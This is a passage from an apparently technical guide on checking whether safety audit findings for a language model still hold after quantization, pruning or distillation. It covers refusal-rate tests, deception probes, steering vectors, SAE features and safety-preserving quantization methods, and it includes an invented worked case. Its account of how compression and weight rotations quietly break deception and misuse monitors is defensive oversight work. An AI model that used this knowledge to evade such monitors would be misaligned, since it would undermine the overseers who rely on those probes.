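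In Haskins and Adams's main task, the model reads sentences that contain a rising series of numbers and has to supply the next one. They disabled attention heads and MLPs in turn by replacing their activations with averages from scrambled examples. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct number minus its score for the last number in the series. A difference of $x$ makes the correct number $e^x$ times as likely as that last number.

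| Job | GPT2 | DistilGPT2 | Change in logit difference when disabled (GPT2, DistilGPT2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find numbers in the text | One head | Kept | −33%, −88% |
| Move numbers to the end of the text | One head | Kept | −42%, −73% |
| Find the last number, to continue from it | One head | Kept | −35%, −78% |
| Notice repeated elements | One head | Dropped | −28%, none |
| Compute the next number | MLPs 9 and 10 | Merged into MLP 4 | not reported |
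| Push towards repeating the last number | MLP 8 | Dropped | Slight improvement, none |

The student, DistilGPT2, kept the main steps of GPT2's circuit but depends much more on each of them. Without its number-finding head, GPT2 still gives the correct answer about 59 times the probability of the wrong one. Removing the equivalent head from DistilGPT2 lowers this ratio from about 43 to 1.6. An auditor who knew only GPT2's circuit would badly underestimate how much damage a fault in that head could do in DistilGPT2.

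Haskins and Adams found the same tendency in BERT and DistilBERT and in Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron-4B. On average, disabling a component hurt the student 2.6 to 4.0 times as much as it hurt the teacher. Some of this follows from size, since each component handles more of the computation in a model with half as many. Haskins and Adams take the result as a sign that students may cope less well with unfamiliar inputs, but disabling components doesn't test that directly. Minitron is a special case because its developers removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B before distilling, so it started with many of its teacher's weights.

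A student can have heads similar to its teacher's and still fail at the task. In a second test, the models had to work out from a sentence which of two people received something. DistilGPT2 had rough counterparts of GPT2's heads for noticing repeated words and for copying the right name, but on average it gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Its logit difference was −0.29, compared with 3.26 for GPT2.

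To make such comparisons faster, Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score. They match each teacher component $i$ to the most similar student component and compute

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\big(1 - |I_{T,i} - I_{S,i}|\big)$$

Here $S_i$ is the similarity of the two components' activations, and $I_{T,i}$ and $I_{S,i}$ are their effects on the task, scaled from 0 to 1. The pair GPT2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.92 on the name task, even though DistilGPT2, the student, fails the task.

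The formula helps to explain why. GPT2 has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, most of which have little effect on any one task, but a pair of unimportant components still counts as agreement if their activations are similar. If the ten components that mattered contributed nothing to the score and the other 146 matched perfectly, $A$ would still be 0.94. An auditor should therefore calculate the score only for the components in the circuit, and check that the student can do the task.

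### Training the student to keep the circuit

A developer can also try to make the student use the teacher's method. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) tried this in *Circuit Distillation*, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teacher and students of 1 and 3 billion parameters. They started from circuits that earlier research had found for tracking which object is in which box and for inferring what a character in a story believes.

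They disabled each relevant head in both models and paired heads whose loss lowered accuracy by a similar amount. They then trained only the student's paired heads, about 11% to 15% of the total, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{pairs}} (1 - \mathrm{CKA})$$

The first term rewards matching the teacher's answers. CKA (centered kernel alignment) measures how closely two heads match in which inputs they represent as similar. It is 1 for a perfect match, and it can compare heads whose vectors have different lengths.

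| Training | 1B, boxes | 1B, beliefs | 3B, boxes | 3B, beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 55% | 72% | 58% |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 75% | 60% | 78% | 63% |
| Teacher's answers, paired heads only | 73% | 59% | 77% | 62% |
| Answers and matched heads | 77% | 64% | 82% | 65% |
| Answers and randomly matched heads | 58% | 49% | 63% | 49% |

The teacher scored 85% on the boxes task and 76% on the beliefs task. Students trained with randomly paired heads did worse than students with no training, so the benefit depends on which heads the developer pairs.

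Ordinary distillation, which trained the 1B student only on the teacher's answers, improved the student's accuracy but made its internals only slightly more like the teacher's. The average CKA of the paired heads rose from 0.37 to 0.41, and the correlation between the teacher's and student's rankings of heads by importance rose from 0.18 to 0.27. This is the most useful result for an auditor because it shows that a student can learn many of its teacher's answers without adopting its mechanism.

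With the extra term, CKA rose to 0.71, as expected, since the training rewarded it directly. Two measures that the training didn't reward also improved. The correlation rose to 0.55, and the share of three key heads' attention on the correct object rose from 37% to 56%, compared with 44% after ordinary training.

The method works only if researchers already know the teacher's circuit and the student can do the task to some extent. The pairing is also crude, since disabling either of two heads can lower accuracy by the same amount even when the heads do different jobs. A correlation of 0.55 still allows for substantial differences, so even with a student trained this way, the auditor should disable the paired heads and confirm their roles before relying on the teacher's circuit.

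## Deciding whether an audit still applies

An audit usually contains several kinds of evidence, and compression can spoil one while leaving the others intact. An auditor should therefore judge it finding by finding, in four steps:

1. List each finding with the evidence behind it. "The model rarely deceives users, and the monitor catches most cases" combines claims about how often a behaviour occurs, how well a probe ranks cases, and where its alarm threshold lies.
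2. Set a tolerance for each finding before testing, based on the decision that the finding supports. If a developer would not release a model that complied with more than 23% of jailbreak prompts, and the audit measured 18%, the tolerance is 5 points.
3. Run the cheapest test on the served build that could overturn the finding.
4. Mark the finding as carried over, carried over after refitting, or void.

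A finding carries over if the old figure or tool works on the compressed build within the tolerance. It carries over after refitting if it meets the tolerance only once the auditor has reset a threshold, changed the strength of an intervention or retrained the tool. Otherwise it is void, including when the test was too small to decide. A void finding is not reliable evidence about the build, so it doesn't show that the build is unsafe.

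A quick test is useful only if a bad result would count against the finding. For a probe, scoring 100 texts on both versions of the model can reveal a shift before anyone collects thousands of benign conversations. For refusal rates, the quickest adequate test is to give both versions the same prompts and compare how often they refuse, because Kadadekar found builds that refused far less even though their quality scores and refusal directions had barely changed.

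### What to expect from each kind of version

The table gives a starting point for each kind of finding. "Confirm" means the finding will probably hold and a small test is enough. "Test" means the finding may or may not hold. "Refit" means the old tool or setting will probably need adjusting. "Void" means the auditor should treat the version as a different model and measure again.

| Finding | 8-bit | 4-bit | Pruned | Distilled, same base | Distilled, smaller |
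|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of refusal or another behaviour | Confirm | Test | Test | Void | Void |
| Reason for one particular reply | Test | Test | Test | Void | Void |
| Removed knowledge stays removed | Confirm | Test | Test | Void | Test |
| Steering vector changes behaviour | Confirm | Test | Test | Test | Refit |
| Probe ranks cases correctly | Confirm | Confirm | Refit | Test | Refit |
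| Probe's alarm threshold | Test | Refit | Refit | Refit | Refit |
| Named SAE feature | Confirm | Test | Test | Test | Void |
| Circuit | Test | Test | Test | Test | Void |

The "same base" column is for a student distilled from a different teacher but built on the same base model as the audited one. For example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct share a base model. The last column is for a smaller student distilled from the audited model itself.

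The 8-bit column assumes plain rounding without fine-tuning. Even then, the auditor should confirm the refusal rate, because one 8-bit AWQ copy of Llama-2 complied with harmful requests 9 percentage points more often than the original. If the provider fine-tuned the model while quantizing it, the auditor should use at least the "same base" column for the internal tools, since fine-tuning damaged far more of Duan's probes than rounding did.

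The circuit entries for quantized and pruned copies are cautious guesses, because the circuit comparisons by Haskins and Adams and by Wadhwa and colleagues covered only distilled students. The entry for steering vectors on same-base students is also a guess, based on how well probes transferred to those students.

### How many prompts a test needs

In a paired test, the precision depends on the churn. Each prompt counts as +1 if only the build complied, −1 if only the reference model did, and 0 if their labels agree. With churn $p$ and a true shift $s$, the 90% interval for the shift extends on each side by about

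$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{p-s^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts. With 10% churn and no true shift, 400 prompts give $1.645\sqrt{0.10/400}$, or 2.6 points, which is enough for a 5-point margin. With 100 prompts the interval extends 5.2 points each way, so it cannot fit inside the margin whatever the result.

A build can fail even when its interval is narrower than the margin, because chance moves the interval's centre away from zero. The last column shows how often a build with no true shift would pass.

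| Churn | Prompts | Interval, each way | Chance of passing a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 5.2 points | 0% |
| 10% | 200 | 3.7 points | 45% |
| 10% | 400 | 2.6 points | 87% |
| 18.5% | 400 | 3.5 points | 50% |
| 18.5% | 800 | 2.5 points | 90% |

Kaya measured a churn of 18.5% for 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B when the model was given the opening of a compliant reply. For the 562 prompts in that test, the formula gives an interval of 3.0 points each way, which matches the one Kaya reported. An auditor can estimate churn from the first 100 prompts and then decide how many more to run, as long as the margin stays fixed.

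Small tests can mislead researchers. Kaya made a 16-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B that contained the 4-bit build's rounded weights, so the two should have behaved almost identically. On the first 150 prompts, the copy shifted by +0.7 points and the build by +4.7. The interval for the difference (copy minus build) ran from −9.3 to +1.3 points, too wide to tell whether the copy matched the build. On all 562 prompts, the shifts were closer, at +4.8 for the copy and +6.2 for the build.

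Rare events need a different calculation. If a behaviour never appears in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A build that shows no failures in 300 trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 1%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. These trials must be independent, so 300 rewordings of one request do not count as 300 trials. If the reference model also passed 300 trials, its true rate might be 0.01% and the build's 0.1%. This tenfold increase would probably go unnoticed, because 300 trials have only about a 26% chance of showing a failure at the higher rate. Testing prompts designed to provoke the behaviour is a better use of effort than adding ordinary ones.

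The auditor should also allow for the number of findings. A test with a 90% interval wrongly passes up to 5% of builds whose true shift is at the margin. With four such findings and independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong pass can reach $1-0.95^4$, or about 19%. An audit with many findings can reasonably use wider intervals for the few that the release decision depends on.

### An invented case

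Suppose an auditor studied a 16-bit chat model with 8 billion parameters, and the provider now serves a 4-bit version. The auditor has both sets of weights. All figures in this example are invented.

| Finding at 16 bits | Tolerance | Result at 4 bits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model complies with 18.0% of jailbreak prompts | Shift within 5 points | 25.0% | Void |
| A deception probe catches 70% of deceptive replies at 1% false alarms | At most 1.5% false alarms, detection within 5 points | 2.2% false alarms; 0.85% after a reset, with 68% caught | Carried over after refitting |
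| A steering vector cuts flattering replies from 40% to 15% | At most 20% with the vector, at most 5 points of maths accuracy lost | 16.5%, with 2.5 points lost | Carried over |
| An SAE feature fires on 80% of false statements and 2% of true ones | At least 70% and at most 5% | 46% and 3% | Void |

To compare refusal rates, the auditor sends 400 jailbreak prompts to the original model and the compressed build. The original complies with 72 and the build with 100. Only the original complies on 16 prompts, and only the build on 44, so the two differ on 15% of prompts (the churn). The compliance rate rises by 7.0 points (the shift), with a 90% interval from 3.9 to 10.1. An 8-bit copy run in the same software complies 0.5 points less often than the original, so the software or the chat template is an unlikely cause of the rise.

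The auditor needed evidence that the rise stays within the tolerance, and the test provided none. It also didn't prove that the rise exceeds the tolerance, because the interval for the rise includes values below 5. The report should replace the 18.0% figure for this build with 25.0% (interval about 21% to 29%).

To check the deception probe, the auditor runs 2,000 benign conversations through both the original model and the build. At the old threshold, the original raises 20 false alarms and the build raises 44. A line fitted to the two sets of scores has a slope close to 1 and an intercept of 0.3 standard deviations, so nearly every score has risen by a similar amount. The auditor uses these conversations to set a new threshold, then tests it on 2,000 other benign conversations and gets 17 false alarms. The 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 1.3%, below the permitted 1.5%.

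The probe then catches 204 of 300 deceptive replies on the build, compared with 210 on the original. It misses 11 that it caught on the original and catches 5 that it missed there. The detection rate changes by −2.0 percentage points, with an interval from −4.2 to +0.2, so the probe is still usable with the new threshold.

**Steering vector.** The auditor adds the old vector at its old strength while the build answers 400 new prompts. The build flatters the user in 66 replies (16.5%), and the 95% upper limit on that rate is 19.6%, just inside the tolerance. On 800 maths problems, steering lowers the build's accuracy from 78.0% to 75.5%, a loss of 2.5 points (interval 0.7 to 4.3). The old vector works well enough that the auditor doesn't have to compute a new one.

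To test the SAE feature, the auditor runs 500 false and 500 true statements through the build. The feature now fires on only 46% of the false ones, far below the required 70%. Its readings correlate at 0.62 with those from the original model. If the difference is independent noise, the noise has about 1.6 times the variance of the signal.

Lowering a threshold cannot recover weak readings, because the SAE sets them to exactly zero. The auditor could instead use the weighted sum that the SAE computes before this step, which works like a probe, or train a new probe for the same concept on the compressed build. Either would be a new tool that needs its own test. Training a new SAE would take more compute, and the old feature might not reappear in it.

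These conclusions apply only to this 4-bit file. The two findings that still held would need retesting if the provider changed the quantization method, even if the new method still used 4 bits.

### Auditing the served build directly

Three of the four checks in the invented case needed the build's activations, so testing whether a tool transfers takes nearly the same access as auditing the build from scratch. Testing for transfer mainly saves the work of discovering features and labelling examples.

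If only the weights are rounded, an easy way to study the model is to write the rounded values into an ordinary 16-bit file and open it in research software. Kaya's two files of this kind produced the same first token as the real builds on 99.5% and 100% of prompts, and their shifts in behaviour were within 1.4 points of the real builds'. But such a file leaves out errors from rounding the activations or the cache, so it is a poor substitute for a build that rounds either.

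Reading activations is harder in the software that serves users. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) explain in *OrigaMI* that this software gets much of its speed from recording a sequence of graphics processor operations and replaying it with fixed shapes and memory addresses. It also mixes tokens from different requests in one batch. Research libraries such as TransformerLens and NNsight make activations easy to access, but Blum and colleagues found them too slow for production. Their system builds reading and steering into the recorded sequence. They tested it in vLLM, a widely used serving program, on four models with ten applications, including SAEs and jailbreak detection, and report negligible slowdown.

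The tool in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) copies each chosen activation to a separate buffer on the graphics processor and moves it to ordinary memory in the background. This slowed offline batches by 0.4% to 6.8% and moderate online traffic by about 6% on average.

Adding a reading point can change the model's output. Serving software often merges neighbouring operations to avoid storing intermediate results, and a reading point between them forces the software to store and round an intermediate result. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, Yu and colleagues found that most reading points, including those in the residual stream, left the output bit-for-bit identical. Reading the attention queries and keys changed the output slightly at 16-bit precision but not at 32-bit. An auditor should therefore compare the build's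 output with and without the reading points before trusting the activations.

Attention scores are the hardest to read, because fast attention code computes them in small blocks and never stores the full set. Yu and colleagues' tool cannot read them, but Blum and colleagues wrote replacement attention code that exports the scores above a chosen threshold. Findings about which tokens a head attends to require these scores, but most probes, steering vectors and SAEs need only the residual stream or a layer's output.

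Simpler tools may be enough for a small audit. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that saves the activations of selected layers for each prompt and can add steering vectors while the model generates text. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for models split across several processors. It reports that earlier methods were largely incompatible with realistic inference above 10 billion parameters, whereas its own method captures activations during the normal forward pass.

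Storage can be a bigger constraint than computation. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation vector, one layer's output takes 8 kilobytes per token at 16 bits. A million tokens would take about 8 gigabytes for one layer and 262 gigabytes for all 32. A probe that runs on the server avoids most of this storage because it saves only one score per token.

These checks require control of the server or a copy of the build. Companies that serve their own models have both, and Blum and colleagues cite Google's deployment of misuse probes in Gemini and Anthropic's evaluation of such probes on production traffic. An outsider with only API access can still repeat the behavioural tests, but can't verify any finding that relies on activations for that build.

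A direct audit can reveal problems that the reference model never had. Kaya's MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B sometimes made up the user's next message, and an auditor working only from the original's findings would have had no reason to check for that. But a direct audit covers only one build, and a popular open model may have dozens. Transfer tests take less work to repeat because the auditor can reuse the prompts, the tolerances and the reference model's labelled replies. With 400 prompts and five builds, the auditor labels 2,400 replies instead of the 4,000 that five separate comparisons would need.

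Auditors can reasonably run the transfer tests on every build and search for new problems in the one that serves most users. They should also search any build that fails several transfer tests, because the damage behind those failures may have caused other faults that the tests don't check for.

### Choosing another format

When a behavioural finding doesn't hold for a quantized build, the simplest remedy is to use a build with more bits. Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, because none of the 8-bit builds shifted significantly after correction for the number of tests. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8.5 gigabytes at 8.5 bits per weight, compared with 4.5 gigabytes at 4.5 bits.

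Adding a few bits is less dependable. The default 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B had shifted by +6.2 points. Halving the group size to 32 weights still gave a shift of +4.1, and mixing 4-bit and 6-bit layers gave +8.0, though both builds use more memory than the default. Q4_K_M is a reasonable next candidate because it shifted neither model Kaya tried it on, but none of Kaya's measurements could predict which builds would shift.

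Changing the quantization method can also make a model's replies much worse. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tested Gemma-7B-Instruct on harmful English prompts. With AWQ, GPTQ, LLM.int8() and FP8 (an 8-bit floating-point format), the share of safe replies stayed within one percentage point of the original model's 92.9%. With SmoothQuant, another quantization method, 99.8% of replies were invalid. None counted as unsafe, so an auditor who looked only at unsafe replies would have recorded an improvement from 6.9% to zero.

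Refitting helps only when a tool has failed. A new threshold can restore a probe's false-alarm rate, but it won't fix a build that complies with more jailbreaks. If no standard format keeps the behaviour within tolerance, the provider can try a quantization method that includes safety in its objective.

### Quantization methods that try to preserve safety

Q-resafe, the method of Chen and colleagues, repairs a model after quantization. It gives the same prompts to the original and the quantized model, then trains the quantized model to prefer the original's answers to its own. It changes only the weights that seem to matter most for safety, scoring each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the prediction loss. On 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat, with harmless training data, harmful requests succeeded 1.8% of the time after this repair, compared with 16.9% to 42.3% for four other quantization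 methods and 0.3% for the original model.

The repair is less local than "patching" suggests, since Q-resafe could update the top 60% of weights in that experiment. The result is a newly trained model stored at 4 bits, so the auditor should expect probes to need repair, as they do after other fine-tuning. For AWQ, Chen and colleagues used a version of Q-resafe that doesn't train the model but keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits. Its rounding error differs from that of ordinary AWQ, and Kaya's results suggest that this difference alone could shift refusal.

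Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, change the goal of quantization itself. Their method uses two reference models, the finished chat model and the base model from before its assistant training. It adjusts the quantization to match the first and move away from the second:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, p_q) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_q)$$

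KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, $p_q$ is the quantized model's distribution over the next token, and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The first term covers the chat model's 500 most likely tokens, and the second covers the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most.

With the method, Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights and activations scored 60.1 on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. It scored 57.5 with the best competing method and 62.6 at full precision. These results may somewhat overstate the gain, because Wee and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ on the same model and benchmark. The four other values they tried gave scores between 58.1 and 59.0.

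The loss can also reward a copy for moving further from the base model than the chat model did. Suppose a reply to a harmful request can start only with "Sure" or with "I", as in "I can't help". The base model starts with "Sure" 60% of the time, and the chat model does so 10% of the time.

| Copy's chance of starting with "Sure" | Distance from chat model | Distance from base model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
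| 30% | 0.12 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10%, the same as the chat model | 0 | 0.75 | −0.56 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 1.14 | −0.84 |

The copy that says "Sure" half as often as the chat model gets a lower loss than a copy that matches it exactly. This example also contradicts Wee and colleagues' claim, made in an appendix, that an exact match gives the lowest loss when $\alpha$ equals 1. In practice the method can overshoot only to a limited extent, because it adjusts a few transformations and leaves the underlying weights unchanged. An auditor should still check whether the build refuses harmless requests more often.

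Those transformations can also break old tools without damaging the model. The method multiplies weights by a matrix before rounding and cancels it elsewhere, so the output at full precision stays the same. Some methods of this kind rotate the residual stream. If each activation vector $h$ becomes $Rh$, where $R$ is a rotation, an old probe with weights $w$ computes $w \cdot Rh$, which may be meaningless. A probe with weights $Rw$ gives the original score, because

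$$(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w \cdot h$$

Rotating a model's activations can change a probe's score even though the model loses no information. For example, a quarter turn moves the vector (3, 1) to (−1, 3), so a probe with weights (1, 0) scores −1 instead of 3. The auditor should ask the provider for the rotation and apply it to every probe, steering vector and SAE before judging whether they still work.

Fine-tuning a chat model for a particular task can weaken its refusals, especially if some of the training data is harmful. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to undo this damage. It trains a probe on each layer of the original chat model to separate harmful from benign prompts. It then picks 8-bit quantization settings for the fine-tuned model that keep benign activations close to their old values and push harmful ones further onto the harmful side of the probe's boundary.

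Q-realign was tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat models fine-tuned on data that was between 0% and 20% harmful. The average harmful score was 37.3% without a defence, 12.7% with the best competing defence and 7.6% with Q-realign. This is good evidence that quantization settings can restore some refusals, but the study doesn't show how well the method would repair damage caused by quantization itself.

Q-realign makes probe results harder to interpret. It moves harmful activations to improve a probe's separation, so a similar probe will probably look better on the repaired build whether or not the model behaves better. Tan and colleagues also measured behaviour, and an auditor who receives such a build should do the same and reset the threshold of any harmful-request probe. The repaired build would also make a poor null build, even at 8 bits, because the method is designed to change the model's activations.

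A developer can instead strengthen the model before quantizing it. In *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), quantizing Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 4-bit weights raised the success rate of harmful requests from 10.7% to 21.0%. After 100 steps of extra safety training and a short refinement with randomly perturbed weights, the 4-bit rate was 9.0%. The extra training alone gave the same rate, so the refinement added nothing on this measure. This approach also changes the 16-bit reference model, so the original audit no longer describes even that version.

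### Checking a repaired build

Each of these methods, like the edit that Chhabra and Khalili proposed for pruned models, improves a particular measure of safety and can change others. In the invented case, suppose the provider uses Q-resafe to bring jailbreak compliance back to 18%. The steering vector passed on the old build by less than half a point, and the probe's new threshold was set for scores that the repair has probably changed. The auditor has to repeat all four checks and add a test of harmless requests, using prompts that were not used in the repair.

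Trying several repairs raises the chance that a build passes by luck. If a provider makes five builds that all sit exactly at the margin and tests each one separately, the chance that at least one passes is up to 23%. The auditor should test the chosen build once more on new prompts and base the verdict on that result alone.
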